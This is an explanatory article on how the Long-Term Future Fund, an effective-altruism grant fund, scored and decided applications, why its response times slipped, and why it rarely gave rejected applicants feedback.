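# How the Long-Term Future Fund handled grant applications, from its process and waiting times to applicants' complaints

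## The fund, its part-time managers and how an application was decided

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that gave donors' money, mostly in small sums, to people trying to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, above all from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics. It came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. It was one of four funds under EA Funds, an organisation that began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2017, left in 2020 and rejoined in mid-2025. Most of the money went to individuals, small projects and new organisations, such as a physicist retraining for AI safety or Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI risk. By EA Funds' count, the LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and August 2026, when its managers announced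 that they were closing it.

Those managers were mostly researchers and founders with other jobs, who read applications for a few hours a week. One served as chair. When the Long-Term Future Fund took questions from the public in December 2020, it had five managers, all volunteers: Matt Wage, then the chair; Helen Toner; Adam Gleave; Asya Bergal, who became chair two months later; and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong.

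### From the form to the bank account

Anyone could apply through an online form, without an introduction to the managers. In 2021 the fund would consider requests for $1,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more. The chair assigned each application to one manager, the primary evaluator, who read it in detail and often interviewed the applicant or sent questions. The evaluator might also read earlier work, contact referees or ask an outside expert before producing a short write-up and a score. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023), answering a question about its April grants, guessed that managers made back-of-the-envelope estimates for only 5 to 20% of grants. One manager often handled several similar applications and didn't need to repeat the estimate for each.

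Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh explained the scoring in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023). The primary evaluator gave each application a number from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold called the funding bar. Managers used the number mainly to indicate how likely the application was to pass. They did not score applications precisely when these were plainly above or below the bar, so the difference between a 3.5 and a 4 carried little information.

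The bar changed with the money available. In the 2020 question session, a manager gave it as 2.5. It was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August 2023. The manager who gave the 2020 figure warned that scores from different periods were not directly comparable, so the two 2.5s may not have been the same standard. Zhang and Parikh estimated that funding everything above 2.5 would cost about $5 million over six months, and everything above 2.0 about $7.5 million.

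Zhang described the kind of application whose outcome depended on these shifts, in which a final-year student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for a stipend to do independent research. A respected mentor may like the project, but the managers do not find it compelling, and the applicant is above average but not exceptional. A stronger track record or unusual dedication would improve the applicant's chances, while signs of dishonesty or reckless unilateral action would reduce them. Zhang put the typical case just above the old bar of 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. The fund could therefore have accepted an application in October 2022 that it would have rejected in December.

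The number of people who scored each application also changed. In the April 2019 round, the managers combined independent votes with discussion until they reached a consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). In a September 2023 question session hosted by Zhang, Habryka said that the vast majority of applications were each evaluated by one manager, and that the chair then sanity-checked the result. But Zhang said two or three people usually rated an application. Daniel Eth, another manager, added that more did so when an application was close to the bar for funding or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Bergal thought the fund's culture had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

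With so few raters, each score had a large effect on the average. For example, a 4 from an evaluator and a 1.5 from a chair average 2.75, which was enough for funding in June 2023 but not in August.

Outsiders could see little of this. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page, the organisation, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations on catastrophic risk. But its evaluators reported conflicts of interest, limited expertise of their own and limited access to information, partly because the fund had never set itself up for outside evaluation. They knew of no clearly better place to give in the field, which is a reason for donors to use the fund but rather weak evidence of how well it handled applications.

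After an application scored above the bar, the charity that legally held the funds had to check that it could make the grant before any money was paid. That charity was CEA in 2019 and, by 2023, Effective Ventures, then the parent of both CEA and EA Funds. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a sister fund that drew on LTFF managers, used the same scoring scale, and ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists the remaining steps in order. Reviewers who know charity law examine the approved grant, and almost all grants pass. The fund then tells the applicant, who signs the paperwork with a grant administrator and waits for the transfer.

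The wait for the money could be longer than the evaluation. In *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!*, Jonas Vollmer (2021), then head of EA Funds, estimated that grantees would receive their money one to six weeks after the decision, typically after three and a half. He allowed about a week for due diligence and up to 31 days for payment, because the organisation paid grants in monthly batches. Someone who needed the money urgently and returned the documents promptly could have it in a few days. Vollmer thought the delay acceptable because most grantees cared more about getting a definite answer than about when the money arrived. That is plausible for a salaried academic, but less so for someone about to live on the stipend. The fund's published response times covered only the period up to the decision.

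Legal checks also affected which projects managers would consider. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), many of the most exciting grants were legally awkward because they went to individuals or for-profit companies or came close to political advocacy. These grants took disproportionate time, and its author admitted gradually coming to choose grants that CEA could comfortably process.

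### How long a manager looked

In the 2023 session, Habryka estimated that the LTFF made about 250 grants a year with around 1.5 full-time equivalent staff. At 2,000 working hours a year each, that is 3,000 hours. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, up from 211 in 2020, so it had roughly three and a half hours for each, including meetings, correspondence and fundraising. Habryka compared the fund with a team at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, where seven or eight full-time staff made perhaps 350 to 450 grants. That team had about three times as much staff time per grant, though Open Philanthropy's grants were far larger.

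Zhang, who had joined as a guest manager in January 2022, defended brief evaluations later that year. He argued that longer study could change the outcome only for borderline applications, because strong ones would be funded and weak ones rejected anyway. A few borderline projects might do great good or great harm, and it was hard to tell which. These deserved more time if it would settle the question, but Zhang thought it seldom would. The rest were borderline because they would not achieve very much either way, and a week of investigation would establish only whether they fell slightly above or below the bar for funding.

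The argument also assumes, as Zhang said, that the best grants are much better than the marginal ones, so misjudging a marginal case does little harm. It assumes too that managers are very busy and have something better to do with the time, such as finding strong applicants who would not otherwise apply. He argued against detailed feedback on the same grounds. The conclusion made him sad, because people who were trying hard to do good did not get the careful consideration they in some sense deserved.

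One reader objected that if the best applications stand out so clearly that grantmakers agree on them, less busy people could pick the same ones and have time left for marginal cases and feedback. There is some evidence that managers often did not agree. In 2023 Zhang described cases where one manager thought a research project might save the world and others considered it useless, and cases where managers weighed the same risk of harm quite differently. This weakens the reader's proposal, since it suggests that the choice of evaluator matters. It is also a problem for the fund, because by then most applicants had one evaluator and a quick check by the chair. Habryka said in the same session that managers had been too overwhelmed to discuss grants much, so few disagreements came up.

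Zhang wrote in 2022 that he would not be surprised if the fund rejected more than half of applications at first sight because they gave no plausible account of how they would improve the long-term future. He was guessing, without a count, and the actual share is uncertain. The fund approved 263 of 878 applications (30%) in the year to March 2023, which is consistent with his guess but also with a much lower share of rejections at first sight.

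### Volunteers, contractors and one employee

In 2021, EA Funds began offering managers pay, as contractors at $40 an hour. It also appointed new managers that year for limited terms, so that it could review their performance periodically. But Parikh, who ran EA Funds, noted in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that people employed by Open Philanthropy worked for the funds as volunteers. Bergal had joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming chair. So she was a volunteer for most of her time as chair, when she assigned the applications, tracked the deadlines and gave most decisions their second look.

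By mid-2023 managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and Bergal suspected the figure was falling. Parikh, the only full-time employee of EA Funds, looked after four funds. Managers came and went quickly, usually because they wanted to concentrate on their main work. Each departure made more work for Bergal, the chair, who found that the newer the evaluator, the longer she had to spend on the application herself. Zhang moved to nearly full-time paid work for EA Funds in 2023, at first temporarily.

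That autumn the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) advertised for its first full-time chair, at a salary of $120,000 to $240,000 a year. In the advertisement, the fund acknowledged that its part-time arrangement "reduces reliability and consistency". It also described a hypothetical day in the job, with an hour for voting on grants and a weekly meeting that left 40 minutes for controversial ones. It cautioned that this description assumed a more competent fund than the existing one. In 2026 EA Funds was still looking for full-time leadership for the LTFF.

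### The case for part-time managers, and against

The fund saw part-time work as more than a way to save money. Its closure announcement says that part of the fund's thesis was that people who spend most of their week running organisations or doing safety research judge such work better than people who spend the week reading proposals. On this view, full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work, rarely gain deep knowledge of any area, and find it hard to back promising but unfashionable ideas. Zhang made a similar point about the chair. He thought that in a highly technical field, the person directing the money need not be a leading scientist but must be good enough to follow the work of those who are.

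Habryka said in 2025 that part-time managers were also easier to recruit, because very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, while plenty will do it for ten hours a week. But he acknowledged that assessing a candidate's judgement takes just as long for a part-timer, that the fund gets only about a quarter of an employee, and that part-timers tend to leave sooner. High salaries might have attracted more people, but he thought suspicion of self-dealing in the nonprofit world made them hard to offer. When the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* called hiring more grantmakers "fairly straightforward", EA Funds strongly disagreed in a reply, arguing that bad funding decisions are very costly.

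A former manager, apparently Rebecca Kagan, argued that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise, and give them more structure and support. She had left because of her duties on the board of Effective Ventures after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism. In her experience, managers had very little time, little training or guidance, and a fair amount of power. She had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision. She thought a fair number of people could do the job well, but said she had never done the hiring and might be wrong.

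Habryka's interlocutor in 2025, who had worked at the advocacy group CAIP, suggested that the fund hire some of the many full-time grantmakers at ordinary philanthropic foundations, who know how to assess a budget or a performance target, and keep its researchers as part-time technical advisers. This seems the most promising of the proposals, because the two sides were largely defending different parts of the work. Expertise matters when a manager has to judge an unusual research agenda, but assigning applications, chasing deadlines and answering emails mostly require someone to be available. Bergal's account of the fund's troubles is largely about those tasks. She pointed out that nobody formally managed the fund managers, which made it hard to count on anyone, herself included, to work reliable hours.

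The closure announcement concedes much of this. It defends part-time judgement but says that focused, dedicated staff are a great benefit for getting through small grants, which were most of what the LTFF made. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, wanted every fund to have full-time leadership and to keep part-time managers for their expertise. He wrote that important things slip without full-time attention, and that some applicants had waited too long for decisions.

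## Rolling applications and missed response times, 2021 to 2024

Until mid-2021 the LTFF took applications in three grant rounds a year. In *Apply to EA Funds now*, a call from early 2021, EA Funds set deadlines in March, June and October, each with a decision date 26 days later. Anyone who missed a deadline had to wait for the next round, which took around five months according to an older call with the same title. The fund offered to look at urgent applications sooner.

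On 17 June 2021, four days after the June deadline, Vollmer announced that people could now apply at any time to the LTFF and to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a sister fund for projects that support the EA movement. The two funds aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. They might answer an urgent one within a few days.

Bergal had pushed for the change. She thought a fund open to anything at any time would find good projects that other funders missed, because those funders either worked in rounds or supported a narrower range of work. In 2023 she still guessed the change had been a "pretty big boost" to the fund's impact. Josh Jacobson, who had received LTFF money, replied to the announcement that he knew of people who would have applied but found no round open, and did something they considered less valuable instead. The new system also suited academics,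 who plan far ahead. Evan Hubinger, a new fund manager, said he would have no qualms about funding a project 6 to 12 months in advance.

### Changing promises

The funds' web pages were out of date from early on. In December 2021 a commenter told Vollmer that the pages still listed the old schedule of February, July and November, and he corrected them within half an hour. Someone considering applying for PhD funding quoted both the new response times and the old deadlines in a comment on *You can talk to EA Funds before applying*, and asked whether the form was due by the next day.

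The website also stated the targets more firmly than Vollmer had. He wrote that the funds "aim to" decide within a certain time, while according to the site the LTFF would respond "within six weeks, and typically in just three weeks". By September 2023 this had become "within eight weeks, and typically in just four weeks".

The fund promised less to applicants with urgent requests each time it changed the wording. At first it asked them to mention their deadline and promised to "see what we can do". It then warned that it might not have the capacity to answer in time. In mid-2023 Bergal decided that this warning was still too weak, and changed the form to say that the LTFF was low on capacity and might miss the applicant's deadline, and to encourage people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere too.

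In March 2024, EA Funds staff quoted a later version of the form when replying to *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* (Igor Ivanov, 2024), a complaint about the sister fund. The form now listed aims of two months for all applications and three weeks for most, with an admission that the funds were currently failing to meet them. One staff member wrote that, as far as they knew, EA Funds had removed every commitment on response times, leaving only "predictions and aspirations". But staff also acknowledged that other parts of the site still gave 21 days as the usual limit for a decision.

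### How long applicants waited

The fund had far more applications to decide on than when it set the targets. Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications roughly quadrupled, from 211 to 878. The number of grants, which take more work than rejections, grew almost eightfold, from 34 to 263, and their total value rose from about $1.3 million to $9.1 million.

Bergal reported in mid-2023 that the median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. She gave a mean of 54 days for the fund's whole history, which is not directly comparable because it covers a different period, and cautioned that the mean was very unstable.

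Even for a single period, response times can have a median of 29 days and a mean of 54. Suppose a fund answers nine applicants after 29 days and a tenth after 279. The median is 29 days, and the mean is 540 divided by 10, or 54. Nine of the ten applicants would consider the fund reasonably quick, although one had waited nine months.

A median of 29 days shows that the fund missed its original target of deciding most applications within 21 days, since half of them took 29 days or more. The median roughly fits the later "typically in just four weeks". If the mean of 54 days describes the same applications, some applicants must have waited well beyond the eight-week limit, because the mean couldn't exceed 42.5 days if half of all answers took no more than 29 days and none took more than 56.

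The fund may still have been faster than before. When it held three rounds a year, someone who had an idea on a random day waited an average of about two months for the next deadline and then 26 days for an answer, if the fund kept to its dates. That total of nearly three months is longer than 54 days. But rolling applicants had only the fund's estimate to plan around, instead of a known decision date.

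### Why the fund fell behind

Bergal wrote her account of the delays as she prepared to step down as chair, and she accepted a fair share of the blame. She thought a fund run by part-time managers without a line manager was badly set up for the workload. Application rounds had made the work manageable because everyone could plan for one busy stretch. With rolling applications, each manager had to track many separate deadlines and work steadily all year.

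The chair, Bergal, was also a bottleneck because her workload grew with the number of applications. She had not increased her hours to match, partly because she had other priorities and partly because she had agreed with Open Philanthropy on how much time she would give the fund. She described herself as "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members had little to do with one another.

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the LTFF received more applications as other funding disappeared. Each decision became harder and more important, and at least one manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. Bergal thought the fund had been significantly less reliable over the previous year, especially in the eight months since the collapse.

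When one reader wondered why the fund didn't automate its deadlines, Zhang said that managers already received automatic notifications. He thought the problem was partly cultural, because people who have ignored one deadline find it much easier to ignore the next.

By September 2023 the LTFF was also short of money. Zhang explained that managers were taking longer to answer applications that scored above the old funding bar but below the new one, because they were holding them in case more donations arrived and trying to refer some of them to other funders. He was also putting fundraising and public communications ahead of answering applicants quickly. Daniel Eth added that a higher bar made borderline decisions more consequential, so managers spent longer on each.

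The fund's payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), dated the worst of the shortage to around September 2023. It attributed the first rise in the bar, at the end of 2022, to the general fall in funding for such projects, and the later rises to the LTFF's own lack of cash. The shortage may explain delays in the second half of 2023, but it explains much less about the period up to April, when the median was already 29 days.

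### Carey's criticism and the fund's defence

In the September 2023 question session, Zhang told a questioner that the median wait was about a month and the average about two, and called this "obviously very bad". Ryan Carey, a reader, replied that the malfunction seemed severe.

He pointed out that the average presumably included many easy decisions, so the hard ones must take even longer. The website still gave eight weeks as the limit. It warned that the fund might miss an applicant's deadline, but he thought it should also have warned that the fund might miss its own, and said how long decisions really took. As he understood it, people who had waited past the limit might still have to send several emails, and wait weeks more, to learn what was going on. He accepted that the managers were trying hard and that donors should probably give the fund some money for now. But part of him thought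 that if the fund couldn't get the basics right, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

Later figures suggest that Carey overestimated the number of easy decisions. Of the 825 applications in the fund's next payout report, managers rejected 153, or 19%, without a full evaluation. In March 2024 EA Funds said that obvious rejections made up less than 10% of the LTFF's applications in the previous month. Quick rejections therefore did not shorten the average response time very much, and a large share of the work was on applications that someone had to read properly. Zhang's guess in 2022 that the fund might reject more than half of applications at first sight also looks too high, at least for these later years.

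Zhang conceded nearly all the criticism. He apologised for the eight-week wording, which he thought the fund had already removed everywhere, and called Carey's doubts about the fund "very fair". He suggested that a new chair could make speed the first priority. He also recommended that donors who wanted something faster consider Manifund, a newer platform that gives budgets to individual grantmakers.

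Parikh disagreed with his colleague. He admitted that the fund was slower than he would like and slower than its website indicated, but he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Longview, the other EA funders with more than a year's record. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF had evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended about $13 million across more than 300 grants, mostly with part-time staff and while dealing with the FTX crash. He thought this compared pretty well. After discussion, he and Zhang agreed that the fund should give applicants more accurate expectations, but that doing so would not have raised its impact by more than 10%. They may be right about the fund's impact, but much of the harm from a wrong estimate fell on applicants.

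Carey answered that a grantmaker has a hierarchy of needs. He was impressed that the LTFF handled so many applications in such varied fields with part-time staff, but said people would still judge it harshly if it struggled with its basic service. He counted an accurate estimate of response times on the website as part of that service, along with a new estimate when the old one had passed, at least for applicants who asked. He said the fund was also failing to meet its own standard for speed. He didn't think the standard unreasonable, since the LTFF was leaner than Open Philanthropy and had, as far as he could tell, been quick in the past.

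Another manager thought this unfair because the number of grants had grown about fivefold in one or two years. The manager expected things to settle once there was a new chair. Carey accepted that a temporary increase of that size could cause real trouble. But a commenter named Rebecca replied that the word "temporary" suggests a couple of months, and that an organisation should have adapted after eight months to two years.

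The later figures support her. The fund received 825 applications in the 11 months to March 2024, or 75 a month, compared with 73 a month in the year to March 2023. Approvals fell to 159. In September, Zhang planned to clear the backlog and then make particular people responsible for other managers' deadlines. He ranked this among the fund's four highest priorities, but not first. Bergal thought the fund should go back to rounds if it could not hire full-time staff within a few months.

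### Other funders' speed

Parikh's comparison has reasonable support. Abraham Rowe, who had raised a lot of money for traditional nonprofits, said in the same exchange that two months was probably faster than 80% of foundations and one month faster than 95%. He guessed that most took three to six months. He also thought, from what he considered a large sample of grants, that EA Funds was on average the fastest of the funders Parikh had named. Several of Open Philanthropy's grantees had told Habryka that it was also having trouble responding promptly.

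The LTFF's median response time of 29 days, and even its mean of 54, were shorter than nearly all the times reported for the other funders. One Open Philanthropy programme told applicants to expect most decisions within three months, but three months or more for requests above $500,000. A member of its staff said that a small project would have taken significantly less time. A grantee from Manifund reported waiting about five months for SFF to decide on what became a $90,000 grant, in a year when SFF was changing its process, and recalled waits of two to three months in earlier years.

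This is weak evidence, though. Open Philanthropy told applicants to expect a three-month wait, but the LTFF's own history shows that such estimates can be far off. The SFF figures come from one grantee. Nobody in these discussions had a distribution of actual waits for the other funders, and Parikh found it hard to learn how much grantmaking they had done. Still, the LTFF was probably about as fast as its peers or faster, at least for a typical application.

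But this doesn't answer Carey's main point. An applicant who expects an answer in three months, and gets it then, can keep a job or apply elsewhere in the meantime, while someone who expects an answer in four weeks may turn down other work. In a reply to the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, a representative of EA Funds said they knew of several valuable projects that had not gone ahead because funders were too slow, and accepted personal responsibility for some of these cases.

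### A four-month wait and a 30-day window

Complaints continued into 2024. Ivanov, a psychotherapist, had applied to EAIF in October 2023 for money to treat people in the EA movement for free. Almost five months later, after 35 emails to three managers, he still had no final answer. He had also stopped taking new clients because he believed the money was coming. Parikh apologised for the poor communication but disputed parts of the account. He said EAIF had rejected the original application and was exploring a different, legally difficult version.

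Ivanov's case was not an LTFF application, but it prompted a comment from someone who had applied to the fund. The commenter had waited four months, had received no reply to emails, and knew a couple of people with similar problems. They called the experience "disrespectful" and could not see why the fund didn't publish its actual response times. This is one person's report, without dates or correspondence, but there is no particular reason to doubt it, since a mean response time so far above the median implies that some people waited about this long.

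Parikh later attributed some bad experiences to applicants. Some took many weeks to answer short questions, and some did not mention that they had received money elsewhere, which made their cases seem more urgent than they were. Others said they had already supplied information, but EA Funds had found it unclear. These problems would explain some long waits, but not unanswered emails.

EA Funds also replied with statistics for all its funds together:

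| Applications submitted in the last | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 60 days | 23 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 25 days | 20 days |

The critic noticed that an application submitted within the last 30 days cannot have waited longer than 30 days, so a four-month wait could not appear in the first row or any other.

The first row, a mean of 14 days for the last 30 days, is almost uninformative. If applications arrive evenly, those from the last 30 days are 15 days old on average. EA Funds said that its figures included undecided applications. If it counted each of these at its age so far, a fund that had decided nothing all month would have a mean of 15 days, one day more than EA Funds reported. Leaving out the undecided applications wouldn't help, because only those decided quickly would remain. EA Funds said that separating the two groups generally changed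 the figures by 0 to 10 days, and a 10-day change would be large for a mean of 14 days.

The longer windows are better evidence. A fund that decided nothing would have means of 30 and 45 days in those windows. EA Funds reported 23 and 25 days, so it must have answered many people within a few weeks. It is unclear how many of them had applied to the LTFF.

The critic asked for statistics on applications at least three months old, including the share still unanswered and how long the fund took to decide 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of them. The critic also wanted to know which applications the figures covered, especially whether they counted hopeless ones that managers rejected immediately, and thought an update every year or two would be enough. EA Funds called the approach reasonable and said it would make a note to add some statistics to its site, but did not commit to doing so because such information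 takes a lot of work to maintain.

*Uncommon career advice* objects that an average wait is little help to someone who has already waited five days longer than that and is wondering whether to send an email. Percentiles would also address this objection.

Applicants who filled in EA Funds' anonymous feedback form rated the application process overall at an average of 4.67 out of 5. They gave averages of 4.58 for processing time, 4.3 for evaluation time and 4.7 for communication with evaluators. These high scores suggest that the angry comments were not typical. But EA Funds could not say at the time what proportion of applicants had filled in the form, and people still waiting for a decision were presumably less likely to have done so. It acknowledged that the scores might not give a complete picture, because most bad experiences came from missed emails and misunderstandings, which were hard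 to count quickly.

Another commenter proposed that someone check every two weeks for applications that had waited about twice the median time and make sure those applicants had current information. EA Funds said it already had some processes like this, and most long delays had unrelated causes, such as a complicated legal question or a bug in its tracking system.

Zhang (2024), in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024*, reported that EAIF had a median response time of 27 days and a mean of 42 over the nine and a half months to March 2024. For grants that EAIF had paid out, the median turnaround was 57 days and the mean 61, although these figures may include some payment time. Successful applicants may therefore have waited about twice as long as the 27-day median suggested. The LTFF's payout report for almost the same months gave no response times.

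## Rejections without reasons and the decline of public explanations

The LTFF usually gave no reasons when it rejected an application, though it had once offered feedback more freely. A commenter recalled a rejection email in which the fund said it had too many applications to provide further feedback. A manager replied that requests for feedback had overwhelmed the fund, so it now offered feedback only when a manager actively wanted to give it.

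In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang wrote that "we rarely give feedback to rejected applicants" and that successful applicants got little. He counted this among the things the fund did badly. A month earlier, he had described writing fairly elaborate feedback for one applicant. Others talked him out of sending it, and he had come to think they were right. He said he would like the fund to give more feedback if it had about three times the capacity, but that hiring a chair, deciding faster and having more people read each application came first.

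Some applicants to the sister funds had the same experience. *hamp s shortform* describes a generic rejection that hamp received from EA Funds after applying for a small community-building grant. The email also included a link inviting hamp to give feedback on how EA Funds had done.

### Zhang's case against detailed feedback

Zhang, who posts online as Linch, defended the practice in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022). He wrote it partly in response to complaints on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One person found it incredibly frustrating not to know why funders rejected their projects, and said that applicants could save the next funder a lot of time if they could pass on the last one's criticisms with a response. Zhang was speaking for himself and had been a manager for only four months. He had learned most of his lessons from senior grantmakers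 and from thinking the problem through, not from his own grants.

He thought that when managers seriously considered a project but rejected it, they usually did so because they doubted the applicant was right for it. The applicant might lack general competence or particular skills, or the fund might have misjudged them. Managers could do little about a poor fit. Someone with a badly planned research project might make an excellent operations manager, but the fund had no good way to find that out, and its managers were not careers advisers.

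He also thought brief comments seldom improve a plan. Improving one takes careful attention and several follow-up calls, and even then it would rarely turn a rejected project into one of the fund's best. Quick comments might do harm, since people can give too much weight to the opinions of someone who controls money. As with long evaluations, he thought managers had better uses for the time, except perhaps to advise the best successful applicants.

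He disliked this conclusion. He enjoyed giving feedback and thought it a basic sign of respect. He had previously urged EA organisations to give it to job applicants who narrowly missed out. But he thought it would be a "dereliction of duty" to make fewer grants to provide it.

The premise about fit matters because it is awkward to tell people that they are the problem, while a fault in a plan can often be explained in a sentence. Bergal had ranked the reasons in the opposite order when the Long-Term Future Fund took questions in December 2020. Leaving aside obvious misfits, she said that most of her rejections were of projects that would not be valuable enough even if the applicant carried them out well, and that doubts about execution came second. Her examples included research on a question she didn't think important, a solution that missed the real bottleneck, and writing that its intended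 audience would not receive well. The applications may have changed in the 17 months between the two accounts, or the two managers may have judged differently. If many rejections were still of the kind Bergal described, the fund could have explained them with little effort.

One critic asked why it mattered if people gave a funder's remarks too much weight, since the fund wasn't paying for the project anyway. The answer was that people may change their plans in the hope of getting money next time. That is plausible, but people also draw conclusions from a funder's silence. Zhang himself complained of hearing that the LTFF did not fund some cause or region, when usually the managers had just not found a suitable applicant there.

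In the 2023 session, a questioner said rejections can heavily discourage newer members of the community. Zhang replied that he was "just one guy" who happened to control some resources, and that the fund had made mistakes and would make more. He said people who still believed in a project should consider continuing in their own time or trying other funders. They could also reapply with a substantially stronger application, he said, though it is hard to know how to strengthen an application without being told why it was rejected.

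### Objections and cheaper forms of feedback

The reader who proposed handing some evaluation to less busy people worried that applicants would otherwise never improve their projects. Zhang broadly agreed and said that funders were already moving that way, but he thought any extra capacity would do more good if used for more grants or more advice for the best grantees. By that reasoning, feedback might never be worth giving, however many staff a fund had, although in 2023 he said that more capacity would change his mind.

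Others asked for much less than detailed feedback. A manager could tick a box to say that the project might do harm, the application was confusing, or another funder was better placed to judge it. Someone replied that writing such a message takes little time, but making sure it doesn't infuriate the applicant takes much more. Zhang repeated that the usual reason was personal, and someone else said that an offended applicant might spend the next five years calling the grantmaker an asshole.

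An applicant who had spent some 50 hours on proposals and received about four rejections from EA funders replied that silence can be insulting too. Knowing the reasons might have led the team to reapply with something better or not at all, and either would have saved the funders time. Another commenter then harshly criticised the team's public pitch, saying that it amounted to a promise to donate the profits if the business became very successful and that it showed no sign of relevant experience. The applicant thanked the critic and asked for a call. This is only one case, and the critic was not turning down a grant application, but the fear of angry applicants may have been exaggerated.

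The most practical suggestion was to send every rejected applicant the same list of the ten most common reasons for rejection. Applicants could work out which reasons applied to them, perhaps with help from a friend who had read the proposal. Bergal's 2020 answer already contained most of such a list. The list would have been less useful than an individual explanation, but it would have taken almost no effort to send and would not have accused any particular applicant of a fault.

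Critics also worried that nobody was checking the managers' judgements. One commenter compared evaluation with academic peer review, in which a reviewer may be one of the few people to read the work closely. The applicant might know something the grantmaker does not, and could reply. Another critic argued that funders should record their reasoning to find their own errors and biases, and could then summarise those records for applicants. The response was that such notes often need significant work before they can be shared. The extra work is a fair objection, but since the LTFF often relied on a single evaluator, the applicant might have been the only other person who knew the project well enough to notice a mistake.

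*Grantmakers should give more feedback*, a later post by the founder of EA Romania, addresses Zhang's argument. At a 2022 conference in London, the founder had asked EAIF about an application, found the answer polite but not very helpful, and met many people with similar complaints. A sceptical commenter thought the case for feedback only gave reasons why more of it would be nicer, without estimating the benefits, much less the costs. Much of this debate lacks such estimates, including Zhang's argument.

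### Reasons the fund kept private

Some reasons for rejection were hard to share. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Zhang warned new donors that a well-known project might be unfunded for a reason they could not see. Managers sometimes relied on private information. Publishing a rejection could look like "punching down" at someone with less power, and could lead other funders to copy a subjective judgement. The risk of public criticism might also deter good applicants.

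Zhang gave two disguised examples. In one, a fund manager had heard rumours about an applicant whose project sounded promising. Zhang investigated and found enough problems with the person's integrity or character to decide against funding. He said such problems could include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or harm to colleagues. In the other, another funder told him of serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. Explaining either decision could expose a source or breach a confidence.

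But most of his examples were more ordinary. An academic had presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common. Several applicants had produced mediocre results with an earlier grant. Zhang thought this might be the most common reason on his list. The fund could presumably have told these people why it rejected them, even if it did not tell the public. Confidentiality explains some of the silence but probably not most of it, especially as Zhang had chosen his examples partly because they involved possible harm.

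Zhang was working on a way for funders to exchange information about applicants, and Parikh said that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing so semi-systematically for about a year. A commenter called Yellow objected that the arguments against publishing a negative judgement also applied to sharing it privately. Yellow thought that a serious matter such as faked data deserved a public statement, and that in most other cases each funder should make up its own mind. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things that they would not tell the applicant.

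Zhang partly agreed. He did not want funders to pass on the mere fact that a proposal had fallen below the bar, or anything an applicant had said in confidence. He was more willing to share concerns about character than about competence. Applicants could still lose several grants over a mistaken concern they never had a chance to answer. Zhang gave the example of an applicant whose history had a few warning signs that worried him. Another funder paid for the work before he finished investigating, and he later became reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true.

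### From long reports to unreported grants

The fund had once explained the grants it approved at unusual length. For the April 2019 round, worth $923,150, the manager most excited about each grant wrote up the reasons, as far as time allowed. One manager tried to give the real reasons for a grant even when others would have been easier to defend. This manager wrote that a doctoral student's work on limiting the side effects of AI systems was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems. The manager admired how the student worked, but would not have recommended so large a grant without endorsements from other researchers. Rejected applicants could learn from these explanations what the managers valued and how unsure they were.

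Explaining grants publicly took time and could also discourage unusual ones. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 session, a questioner suspected that managers were avoiding grants that would look strange to donors. One manager thought that explainable decisions improved accountability and attracted donations. Another agreed that there had been pressure to make safer grants, and believed this pressure had made the fund much less valuable.

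As chair, Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports because evaluating applications was already overwhelming the fund. A database of grants replaced the reports. She had hoped that managers would still publish explanations on their own, but later thought it was obvious that they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged them. She also let some grantees stay out of the public record, which she believed brought in better opportunities.

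In her 2023 account, Bergal described both changes as a trade-off between contributing to public knowledge and making more good grants, and said she had always cared more about the grants. She still thought the choice had been right, though she accepted that others could disagree. She regretted that there had not been more reports, and several people had told her they were disappointed. The fund did publish another report that year, and she expected it to publish more as it did more of its own fundraising.

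Her argument is reasonable if each hour spent writing meant an hour less for evaluation. But outsiders trying to work out what the fund would pay for now had an incomplete list of successful applications, mostly without reasons, and no list of rejected ones. In the September 2023 session, someone asked for a public list of the real applications that the fund would have supported with more money, ideally with their scores, so that other donors could fund them. Parikh asked whether anonymous descriptions would be enough, and gave a fictional example.

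Fictional examples became the fund's main substitute for public explanations. After two such lists in 2023, it published *the grant decision boundary*, a list of disguised applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. One was for a six-month stipend to continue independent research on detecting deception by AI systems. The list was mainly meant to appeal to donors by showing them roughly what more money would fund. It was less useful to applicants, because two people can propose almost the same project but differ in the personal qualities that Zhang considered decisive.

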